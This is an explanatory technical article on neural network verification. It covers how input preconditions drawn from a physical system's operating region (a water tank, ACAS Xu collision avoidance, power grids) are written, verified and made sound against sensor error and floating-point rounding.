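# Input Preconditions: Limiting Guarantees for Learned Models to the Operating Region of a Physical System

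## What is a guarantee that holds only for certain inputs?

An input precondition is a condition that a learned model's inputs must meet for a claimed guarantee about its outputs to apply. Engineers use such conditions when a model trained on examples, usually a neural network, processes sensor data from a physical system or helps control it. The system may be an aircraft avoiding other aircraft, a power grid, or a pump that doses a drug. Engineers can rarely prove that the model behaves acceptably on every list of numbers it could receive, but a physical system produces only a small part of those lists. For example, a water tank does not fill in a second, and a helicopter does not fly at 900 metres per second. If a proof covers the inputs that can occur, it matters much less that it leaves out the rest, although much of the difficulty is in knowing which inputs can occur.

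A neural network is a function f that turns a list of n real numbers into a list of m real numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) builds this function from two kinds of step. An affine step multiplies the incoming numbers by constants and adds another constant. An activation step then applies a nonlinear function to the result. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, the affine step 2x + 1 followed by a ReLU gives f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Training sets the constants, which stay fixed afterward, so the trained network is a long but ordinary formula.

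What can one prove about such a formula? Hardly that it is always right, Albarghouthi argues, since people train networks for tasks like recognising a cat because they cannot define those tasks mathematically. They can still state a partial requirement of the form

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

A specification consists of a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q that the output must satisfy whenever P holds. One of Albarghouthi's examples comes from aircraft collision avoidance. The precondition is that the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while one's own aircraft is fast. The postcondition is that the network's score for "do nothing" stays below 1,500. The system picks the action with the lowest score, so a low score for "do nothing" makes the system more likely to hold course.

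A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given network meets a specification or to find a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the report of a contest between verifiers, defines their task this way. A test checks one specific input, while a proof covers every input in a region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Such proofs require a lot of computation, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

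### Two readings from a tank

Suppose a gauge measures the water level in a tank 10 metres deep at fixed intervals. A small network takes two successive readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 10, and sets the speed of a drain pump:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 8).

The first term grows when the level is rising, and the second grows when the level is above 8 metres. The pump's motor tolerates commands up to 3, so the postcondition is f ≤ 3.

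The claim is false if the only condition is the range of the gauge. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, the first term is 20 and the second is 2, so f = 22, and f exceeds 3 on about 37% of the square of possible pairs. But no real tank goes from empty to full between two readings. If the pipes limit the change to 0.5 metres in either direction, we can add |x₂ − x₁| ≤ 0.5 to the precondition. Then the first term is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second is at most 10 − 8 = 2, so f ≤ 3, which completes the proof. The margin is zero, because the pair (9.5, 10) gives exactly 3.

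The pairs that satisfy this precondition form a diagonal band across the square. The two right triangles outside the band have legs of 9.5, so their areas add up to 9.5² = 90.25 out of 100. The guarantee therefore covers only 9.75% of the square, but that includes every pair the tank can produce. The guarantee depends on an input pattern, which is a relation among several input values. Separate limits on x₁ and x₂ could not express this relation.

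A falling level adds nothing to the first term, so the proof needs only x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5. This one-sided condition is logically weaker than the band because more inputs satisfy it, 54.875% of the square instead of 9.75%. The guarantee is therefore stronger, and it holds even if a pipe bursts and the tank empties between two readings. A proof of f ≤ 3 under the one-sided condition also covers the band, but the reverse does not follow. The weakest precondition that ensures f ≤ 3 is the preimage of the permitted outputs, which is the set of all inputs with f ≤ 3 and takes up 62.875% of the square. If every input satisfies the precondition, the claim about the pump is false.

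If P is tightened so far that no input satisfies it, a verifier will confirm any postcondition, because no counterexample can exist. For example, no pair satisfies x₁ ≤ 4, x₂ ≥ 6 and |x₂ − x₁| ≤ 0.5, so under this precondition a verifier will confirm even f ≤ −1, although f is never negative. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a requirement that an acknowledgment eventually follows every request, which a system meets trivially if it never issues a request. They cite researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each such pass pointed to a real mistake in the design, the specification or the environment. That figure dates from 1997 and concerns chips, so it gives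 no rate for neural networks, but the mechanism is the same.

The request example also shows that a precondition can be logically satisfiable even if no input in practice ever satisfies it. A proof about levels above 9 metres is useless for a tank with an overflow pipe at 8.5 metres. A simple safeguard is to find an input that satisfies P before trusting the proof, preferably one from the machine's logs.

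Researchers have spent most of their effort on a narrow kind of precondition. Local robustness requires that a network give the same answer for an input x₀ and for everything near it:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀).

Local robustness has the same general form, with a small ball around one data point as P. (For a classifier, the predicted class replaces the raw output.) In the tank, a ball of radius 0.1 around the pair (5, 5), with distance measured as the larger of the two coordinate differences, is a square that covers 0.04% of the inputs. Covering the band would take at least 244 such squares, and the number rises steeply with each added input variable. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) object that local robustness guarantees nothing for inputs that nobody selected, and that people select the centres ad hoc. They consider global robustness, which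 requires the same of every pair of nearby inputs in the whole space, too strong for most real networks to satisfy. They propose requiring robustness with high probability under the distribution of real inputs. A precondition based on physical limits also lies between local and global robustness, but its guarantee covers all inputs that satisfy the precondition.

### Four sets that rarely coincide

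A claim about the tank involves four sets of inputs. The numerical inputs are all the pairs that the network's format accepts. The operating region contains the pairs that this tank, with its pipes and gauge, can produce in its intended use. The precondition is the set that the engineer wrote down. The training data are a finite list of recorded pairs, perhaps from a dry summer when the level stayed between 3 and 7 metres.

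Engineers receive the operating region as a document, not as a mathematical set. This document, the operational design domain (ODD), lists the operating conditions for which the designers built the system. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, according to the definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the term to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). But a network does not receive rain or time of day as numbers, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that boundaries drawn for the whole system do not always match boundaries in the data.

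Even when every input is a plain sensor value, the permitted numerical inputs can extend beyond the operating region. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, describe a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, which no on-board sensor measures. It takes 14 flight parameters at 25 successive moments, half a second apart, for a total of 350 numbers. The ODD gives each parameter a lower and an upper bound. With a speed range of 0 to 90 metres per second, the bounds alone allow a flight in which the speed jumps from 0 to 90 in half a second. A verifier may therefore return counterexamples that no helicopter could produce, and the engineers then either abandon a sound network or retrain it to behave well in situations that will not arise. The excess is far greater in image recognition, where, as Albarghouthi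 remarks, most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise.

A precondition can also fail to match a network's numerical inputs because the two use different units. Many networks take values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the precondition is in metres and the network expects rescaled values, the verifier proves something about the wrong inputs. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, guards against this by describing a clinically viable patient in meaningful quantities, each with its own range, and including the rescaling in the specification.

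If the precondition is wider than the operating region, the proof takes more effort and may fail, but a successful proof still covers the machine. A precondition that is too narrow is more dangerous because it leaves some real inputs without a guarantee. For example, if somebody fits a larger inlet pipe and the tank can rise by 0.6 metres between readings, the pair (9.4, 10) becomes possible, and f = 3.2. The old proof is still valid, but it no longer covers the tank. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) measures this gap by coverage, the fraction of relevant inputs that satisfy the precondition of at least one specification in a set. A runtime monitor, a program that checks the precondition during operation, can detect inputs outside the precondition.

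Training data are isolated points, and good results on them do not guarantee the network's output for any other input, inside or outside the operating region. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the mismatch between training data and the operational design domain (ODD) with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, so an ODD check would reject it. The check would accept a rare European sign, although the detector may have seen too few examples to learn it. It would also accept other signs within the ODD that the detector may miss because of how its developers set up the training.

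For this reason Valot and colleagues allow the ODD bounds to be narrower than the sensor ranges wherever data are thin or the model performs badly. A proof does not need data inside the precondition, because the verifier uses only the formula. The tank's summer log therefore does not weaken the proof of f ≤ 3 at 9 metres. But f ≤ 3 is a crude postcondition, and a pump command can satisfy it and still be poor. The engineers could not specify a correct output for each input when estimating the helicopter's weight, so they set a statistical target of a mean error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, which they check on separate test data. Such a target depends heavily on whether the data resemble future flights.

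Tying the precondition too closely to the data also fails. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, verifiable balls around the training images contained 0% of the unseen test images. An image altered to fool the network can be closer to a training image than an unaltered image of the same digit is, so any ball small enough to exclude the altered image also excludes the unaltered one. When the researchers replaced the balls with a condition on which of the network's internal neurons are active, the verified regions contained up to 84% of the test images. However, the new condition describes the network's interior, and it is hard to say what it means for the object in front of the sensor.

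### From a proof about a model to a claim about a machine

The proof about the tank concerns a formula. The owner of the tank wants to know about a pump. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what has to hold between the two. They write m for the model, x for the material used in designing it (training data, calibration logs), w for the real system and e for the environment in which it runs. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x that one can prove at a desk. An operational guarantee G is a property of w and e that could turn out false in the field. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, and it carries the result across:

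(Ĝ holds for m, x) and (A holds for w, e, m, x) ⇒ (G holds for w, e).

For the tank, Ĝ is the proof that f ≤ 3 on the band, and G is the claim that the pump never receives a command above 3. A has to include the statement that real pairs of readings stay in the band, which a limit on the water alone does not ensure. If the gauge can err by 0.1 metres either way, a true rise from 9.4 to 9.9 may appear as a rise from 9.3 to 10, and f = 3.4. If one reading goes missing, the network compares levels two intervals apart, and f can reach 4. Both failures can occur while the pipes work as designed. Li and colleagues also insist that an assumption be satisfiable, which rules out the empty precondition, and falsifiable, which rules out formulas such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

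Li and colleagues examined the assumptions and guarantees in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, then sorted the assumptions under 14 labels and the guarantees under 9, allowing more than one label per item. Of the assumption labels, 53.8% concern the model, mainly how it abstracts from reality and whether it is faithful.

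The label closest to a precondition on the operating region is the "state envelope", a declared set of starting or operating states within which a claim holds. It makes up 6.0% of the total. As the researchers expected, it appears with guarantees that a feasible course of action exists, but it also accompanies a notable share of the safety and robustness guarantees. They conclude that many of these safety and robustness guarantees hold only from particular starting states, so two methods both called "robust" may cover regions that don't overlap. They ask authors to report the shape and size of the starting set and how the result changes with it.

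Sensing and perception account for just 8.5% of the assumption labels, and perception has a smaller share in safety guarantees than in guarantees of feasibility or performance. This is worrying because a gauge error of 0.1 metres was enough to invalidate the result in the tank example. The survey cites work by Yang and Ozay as a model of good practice, because their safety proof holds only under an explicit limit on how many measurements may go missing within any window of a given length.

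Assumptions about neural networks are even rarer. Those that appear are mostly about properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Most authors treat the network as another smooth function, so when a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

These counts may be inaccurate. The broad label for abstraction, 35.5% of the total, may include statements about sensors and networks that belonged under other labels, and Li and colleagues double-coded only a sample of 10–20%. They also acknowledge that their selection favours verification papers, and that an author short of pages may omit an assumption that the engineers did check. Even so, they ask authors only to report bounds on how fast a network's output can change, its calibration errors and the limits of its operating domain, none of which requires new analytic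 tools.

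## How is an input condition written so that a verifier can use it?

An engineer may describe part of an operating region in words such as "the intruder is far away and slow". A verifier needs the same condition written as inequalities on the network's numerical inputs. Sometimes a range for each input is enough. Other conditions relate several inputs, or two runs of the network, and usually take more work to verify.

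### Ranges, and the ACAS Xu networks

The simplest precondition gives every input a lower and an upper bound. These bounds define a box and take only 2n numbers for n inputs. A box can represent the limits of a sensor or the speed range of an aircraft, but not how one input depends on another.

The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft. The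 network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

ACAS Xu uses the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to choose among 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible advisories and nine time steps. The networks do not receive these two quantities as inputs, so the choice of network specifies part of every ACAS Xu precondition.

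Katz and colleagues tested ten specifications, which they call properties. Property 1 is the example quoted earlier from Albarghouthi's book. In physical units it reads

ρ ≥ 55,947.691 ft, v_own ≥ 1,145 ft/s, v_int ≤ 60 ft/s ⇒ score of "clear of conflict" < 1,500.

The networks take inputs that have been normalized, by subtracting a fixed mean and then dividing by a fixed range, rather than values in feet. The limits that the property leaves open come from the region for which the developers built the networks.

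| Input | Physical range | Subtract | Divide by | Normalised range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.679858 |
| θ | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| ψ | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 0 to 60 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |

The scores have a scale of their own, on which 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.518884) / 373.94992 = 3.991126. The verifier then receives this query, in which X_0 to X_4 are the inputs in the order of the table and Y_0 is the score of "clear of conflict":

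```
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))    (assert (<= X_0 0.679858))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))   (assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))   (assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))   (assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))   (assert (<= X_4 -0.45))
(assert (>= Y_0 3.991126))
```

The last line requires a high score, although the property requires a low one, because the query describes a counterexample. "Every input that satisfies P has an output that satisfies Q" means the same as "no input satisfies P while its output violates Q", and a solver is good at searching for one assignment of numbers that meets a list of conditions. If it finds one, it returns "sat" (satisfiable), and the numbers are the counterexample. If it can show that none exists, it returns "unsat", and the property holds.

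Property 1 covers roughly 0.02% of the volume of the networks' input space, because its distance range is about 8% of the full range and each speed range is 5%. The speed of 1,145 feet per second is about 349 metres per second, slightly above the speed of sound at sea level, so the proof does not apply to a drone that never flies that fast.

Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds, or about 110 hours. Property 2 makes similar assumptions and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The fault was therefore in the specification, and recognizing it required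 knowledge of the system.

Properties 3 and 4 assume an intruder directly ahead and forbid "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks to which they apply. It also proved Property 5, which assumes a nearby intruder approaching from the left and requires a strong right turn. Property 7 assumes a large vertical separation and forbids strong turns. Reluplex timed out on it, which Katz and colleagues attributed to the large input region and the particular network. Property 8 assumes a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", and allows only that advisory or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample to it. Each of these preconditions describes a single moment without specifying how the two aircraft got there.

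### Relations, unions and repeated runs

A linear relation bounds a weighted sum of inputs, as in c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ d. It can limit the change between two readings, as in the tank example, or require that the flows into a junction equal the flows out of it. Some verifiers can handle linear relations with almost no extra computation. Reluplex, for example, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, so it adds a linear relation as one more row in a table that already holds the network's affine steps.

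Some regions must be written as a union of several sets. The angle θ jumps from π to −π directly behind the aircraft, so "the intruder is behind" becomes two intervals, [π/2, π] and [−π, −π/2]. Unions can also describe separate operating modes, such as a pump that is either off or above its minimum speed. The verifier must prove the postcondition on every piece, and when several inputs are split this way, their numbers of pieces multiply.

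Input conditions become nonlinear when the physics involves products or angles. An intruder's sideways offset from the line of flight of the aircraft using the network is ρ·sin θ, so "the intruder is within 500 feet of the line" is nonlinear in the network's inputs. The equations for alternating-current power grids contain squares, sines and cosines. A solver for linear inequalities cannot take such conditions directly, so the verifier has to enclose each curve between simpler bounds and divide the region until the bounds are tight enough.

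The most demanding conditions concern two runs of a network. Monotonicity, for example, requires that the pump command not be lower in the run where the water rises further from the same starting level. With primes marking the second run's inputs, the precondition is x₁ = x₁′ and x₂ ≤ x₂′, and the postcondition is f(x₁, x₂) ≤ f(x₁′, x₂′). A condition on a single input cannot express this, so the verifier has to treat the network as two copies side by side. For ACAS Xu that means 10 inputs and 600 ReLUs. Each ReLU has two possible states, so the number of combinations rises from at most 2³⁰⁰ to at most 2⁶⁰⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations, but Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

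### How verifiers use the precondition

The method that needs the least computation starts with an interval for each input and computes an interval for every later value in the network, using rules such as [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. In the tank example, where f = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 8), both readings lie in [0, 10]. The interval for x₂ − x₁ is then [−10, 10], so the method gives only the bound f ≤ 22, which is the value of f at the impossible pair (0, 10).

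The condition x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5 does not help a method that keeps only the range of each reading. It rules out many pairs, but each reading alone can still have any value from 0 to 10, so the method loses the relation before the first ReLU.

Dividing the region into smaller boxes recovers part of the loss. If we cut the range of x₁ into 200 strips of width 0.05, the difference within a strip is at most 0.55, and the method proves f ≤ 3.1. But the method can't prove f ≤ 3 with any finite number of boxes, because some box must contain the corner (9.5, 10) and permitted pairs slightly below and to the left of it. That box also contains forbidden pairs like (9.49, 10), where f = 3.02.

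A star set keeps the relation between the two readings because it describes a set of points as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with linear inequalities on the weights. For the tank, the weights can be the two readings, and the inequalities are the two ranges and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5. An affine step changes the centre and the directions but not the inequalities. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, an exact method splits the star in two and adds an inequality to each piece that fixes the input's sign. The tank's two ReLUs give at most four pieces. In the piece where both are active, f = 2(x₂ − x₁) + (x₂ − 8), which the inequalities limit to at most 1 + 2 = 3. In the other pieces, f is at most 2.

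A mixed-integer encoding hands the whole network to an optimisation program at once. For a ReLU with input z between known bounds l and u, where l is negative and u positive, it introduces a switch b that must be 0 or 1 and requires of the output y that

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

With b = 1 these inequalities force y = z, and with b = 0 they force y = 0. The precondition's inequalities go into the program directly and also tighten l and u. In the tank, the relation lowers u for the first ReLU from 10 to 0.5. A ReLU needs no switch if the bounds show that its input never changes sign. Reluplex also benefits from tighter bounds. After it had fixed the state of about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the state of all the others.

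Most of today's leading tools bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs, and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. Boxes suit this method well because a linear function can be maximised over a box by choosing one end of each input's range, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of boxes at a time. If the precondition includes a relation between inputs, finding the maximum generally requires solving a small optimisation problem.

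### What the VNN-LIB format can express

Engineers usually write specifications in VNN-LIB, a file format that many verifiers read. The query for property 1 above follows the style of version 1.0. That version allowed unions of boxes, but according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it could not express linear arithmetic constraints or properties that apply a network more than once. It also had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own reader and the tools accepted slightly different files.

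Some benchmarks get around these limits by changing the network. One competition benchmark (a set of related verification problems) requires a taxiing controller's output to stay within a bound that is a linear function of its input. Its network has an added connection that copies the inputs to the output side, followed by a linear layer that evaluates the function. Because the format had no sines or cosines, a power grid benchmark includes a second component that computes how far a predicted solution violates the grid's equations.

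The same method works for the tank. We give the network a second output, g = x₂ − x₁, and ask the verifier for an input with f > 3 and g ≤ 0.5. The input precondition is now a bound on a single output. The proof is as good as before, but it applies to a modified network, so somebody has to check that the modification is correct.

Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types, with parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. A specification can refer to several networks and include arithmetic relations, including nonlinear ones. A user can therefore write the tank's relation in the file as a relation between inputs, without changing the network.

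### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between neural network verifiers. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and the organisers used 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams submitted 13 tools, which the organisers ran on 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. An instance is one specification for one network with a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

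The tool α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344.0 of 2,400 possible points and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points. PyRAT followed with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5.

On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The solved instances include property 7, and property 1 on the four networks where it had timed out in 2017. Many of the proofs took only two or three seconds on a graphics processor. The 47 counterexamples should not be counted as 47 dangerous faults, because 15 of the 186 instances apply a property to a network for which Katz and colleagues did not intend it. They restricted property 2 to 36 networks and properties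 3 and 4 to 42 each, but the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45.

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions of VNN-LIB. Four others, with 50 instances each, existed only in version 2.0. Two of them use ACAS Xu networks and have "monotonic" and "isomorphic" in their names, one concerns adaptive cruise control with nonlinear conditions, and one is called "smart turn multimodal". Ladner and colleagues published their report before receiving descriptions of these four benchmarks, so the results are more informative about the tools than about the systems.

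Only α,β-CROWN solved all 200 instances. On the isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark, it proved 46 instances and refuted 4, while PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38. PyRAT and Vibecheck had both solved every instance of the older ACAS Xu benchmark, which fits the expectation that richer specifications are harder, although the time limits also differed slightly. The monotonic and "smart turn" benchmarks are less informative because every solved instance had a counterexample, so no tool had to prove a property.

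A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample, but the rules don't require comparable evidence for a claimed proof. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, reports "unsat" when it finds no violation. Its creator calls these answers unsound, yet the tool earned 84.4% of the points on ACAS Xu without a penalty. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal.

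### Why the precondition gets no tolerance

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the specification by a small fixed amount, but this changed the property being checked. Suppose the organisers permit an error of 0.0001 in the tank's precondition. The pair (9.4999, 10) then counts as an input, although the level rises by 0.5001, and it gives f = 3.0002. One verifier could correctly prove f ≤ 3, another could submit this pair as a counterexample, and the judges would have to accept both.

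Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the postcondition exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but its answer cannot count against a tool that reported "unsat".

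This compromise can leave contradictory results unresolved. On the 50 cruise control instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one instance must therefore have received both a proof and a counterexample, yet none of the three tools lost points. The tolerance on outputs probably explains this.

Whether a condition is an input or output constraint also affects its tolerance. If an engineer copies the tank's relation to the output side to suit version 1.0, it receives the tolerance of 0.0001. Version 2.0 lets the engineer state the relation as an input constraint, which receives no tolerance.

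Exactness is hard because computers store most decimal numbers only approximately. In the common 32-bit format, the nearest value to 0.6, the normalised distance limit in property 1, is about 0.600000024. This shifts the limit by 0.0014 feet, which is too small to matter to a pilot, but two verifiers can give different results for an input that lies between the two values. Each further operation may round again, and Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that even the order of additions can change a result. If a verifier computes an upper bound of 2.9999999 when the true maximum is 3.0000001, it wrongly reports a proof that the maximum is below 3.

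Directed rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed interval always contains the true one. PyRAT uses directed rounding on an ordinary processor, but its graphics processor version relies on a software library that offers no control over rounding. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its table if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness, so the same caveat applies to their ACAS Xu proofs.

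A test by Tsao and Talbot gives some evidence of how often rounding leads to a wrong answer. They ran five verifiers on nine small synthetic problems and switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that many tools run first. On two of the problems, both α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT reported proofs, while three other tools found counterexamples. Nine problems is a very small sample, and the test does not separate rounding errors from ordinary programming errors. With their normal settings, neither tool gave a wrong answer on the full set of 100 such problems in the 2026 competition. Sound verification was also slow. Tsao and Talbot's own tool, which uses directed rounding, solved only two of the nine problems with five minutes for each, and PyRAT's sound mode solved one.

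The errors can be very small. In a separate test on a system of nonlinear equations, Tsao and Talbot found that the commercial optimiser Gurobi returned three values outside intervals guaranteed to contain a solution, but only by a few units in the fourteenth decimal place. An engineer can usually absorb errors of this size by proving a slightly stricter postcondition than the machine needs, but this isn't possible for the tank because its margin is zero.

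## How are physical limits turned into conditions on inputs?

The proof for the tank relies on the level changing by at most 0.5 metres between readings. An engineer has to derive this limit from the pipes, the shape of the tank and the gauge.

### Six steps from a tank to a set of inequalities

1. List the physical variables. The tank has a level h, an inflow q_in and an outflow q_out.
2. Bound their ranges and rates of change. The tank is 10 metres deep. Suppose that the inlet and the drain each carry at most 1 cubic metre of water per second.
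3. Add conservation laws and geometry. Water does not vanish, so the volume changes by (q_in − q_out)·Δt during an interval Δt. If the walls are vertical and the floor has area A, the level changes by (q_in − q_out)·Δt / A. With A = 20 square metres and a reading every 10 seconds, the change is at most 1 × 10 / 20 = 0.5 metres in either direction.
4. Map states to sensor readings. The network receives the numbers that the gauge reports, which may differ from h.
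5. Widen the set by the sensor error. The precondition has to include every pair of readings that the true levels and the errors can produce together.
6. Normalise. Apply the rescaling that the network expects to every inequality, including the relations between inputs.

The limit of 0.5 metres assumes vertical walls. If the tank narrows from 20 to 16 square metres near the top, the same inflow raises the level there by 0.625 metres in 10 seconds, so the engineer should divide by the smallest area. For the outflow, the engineer should use the drain pump's full capacity, not the speed that the network normally commands. The network controls the pump, so using its normal speed would make the precondition depend on the behaviour it is supposed to guarantee.

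Many gauges measure something other than the variable on the list. A pressure sensor on the floor of the tank measures ρgh, where ρ is the density of the liquid and g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its electronics divide this by a fixed value of ρg to get the level. If that value is based on fresh water at 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and the tank contains seawater at 1,025, every level reads 2.5% too high. A full tank then reads 10.25 metres, a rise of 0.5 metres reads as 0.5125, and f can reach 2 × 0.5125 + 2.25 = 3.275.

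Now suppose that the gauge measures the level directly, with an error of up to 0.05 metres either way. If the first reading is 0.05 metres too low and the next is 0.05 metres too high, a true rise of 0.5 metres appears as 0.6. Readings can also lie slightly outside the tank, so the widened precondition is

−0.05 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 10.05 and |x₂ − x₁| ≤ 0.6.

When the true level rises from 9.5 to 10 metres, the readings can be 9.45 and 10.05. Then f = 2 × 0.6 + 2.05 = 3.25, and the claim f ≤ 3 fails. A more accurate gauge would not make the claim true, because with an error of e metres the maximum is 2 × (0.5 + 2e) + (2 + e) = 3 + 5e, which exceeds 3 for any positive e. Cutting off all readings above 10 metres lowers the maximum only to 3.2, because the readings 9.4 and 10 remain possible. The engineer has to change the machine, the network or the claim. An inlet that carries only 0.75 cubic metres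 per second, which limits the true rise to 0.375 metres, would restore f ≤ 3, as would an overflow pipe at 9.75 metres. With a motor that tolerates 3.25, the claim could be relaxed to f ≤ 3.25.

The amount of widening depends on what the engineer knows about the error. If the gauge is mounted 0.05 metres too high or too low, both readings contain the same error, which cancels in the difference. The maximum of f is then only 3.05. If the manufacturer's figure of 0.05 metres is instead two standard deviations of a normally distributed error, the error has no hard limit. About 4.6% of readings have a larger error, and if the errors are independent, about 9% of pairs include such a reading. Some of those pairs will violate the precondition, so the guarantee covers most pairs but not all.

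Rescaling is simple arithmetic, but engineers have to apply it to the relations as well as the ranges. Suppose each input is xᵢ = mᵢ + rᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the normalised value that the network receives. The relation c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ d then becomes

c₁r₁z₁ + … + cₙrₙzₙ ≤ d − (c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ).

If the tank's network expects levels divided by 10, the normalised readings differ by at most 0.06, and each lies between −0.005 and 1.005. An engineer who assumes that normalised inputs always lie between 0 and 1 would leave the highest readings out of the proof.

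### Power balance in an electricity grid

In a power grid, a conservation law links all the inputs, because generators must at every moment produce as much power as consumers use and the lines lose. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used this law as an input condition for networks that classify operating points as safe or unsafe. An operating point records what each generator produces and each load consumes. It is safe if the grid stays within the limits of its generators and lines even after any single line on a given list fails, a condition engineers call N-1 security.

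Grid operators can check this without a neural network, but the conventional calculation is slow. On a test system with 14 buses (nodes where lines, generators and loads meet), it took 0.22 seconds on average for one operating point, including a check of whether the grid would settle after a small disturbance. The neural network took 0.00007 seconds. Operators could therefore use the neural network to screen many operating points and reserve the slow calculation for the doubtful ones, provided they know how the network behaves between the points where it was tested.

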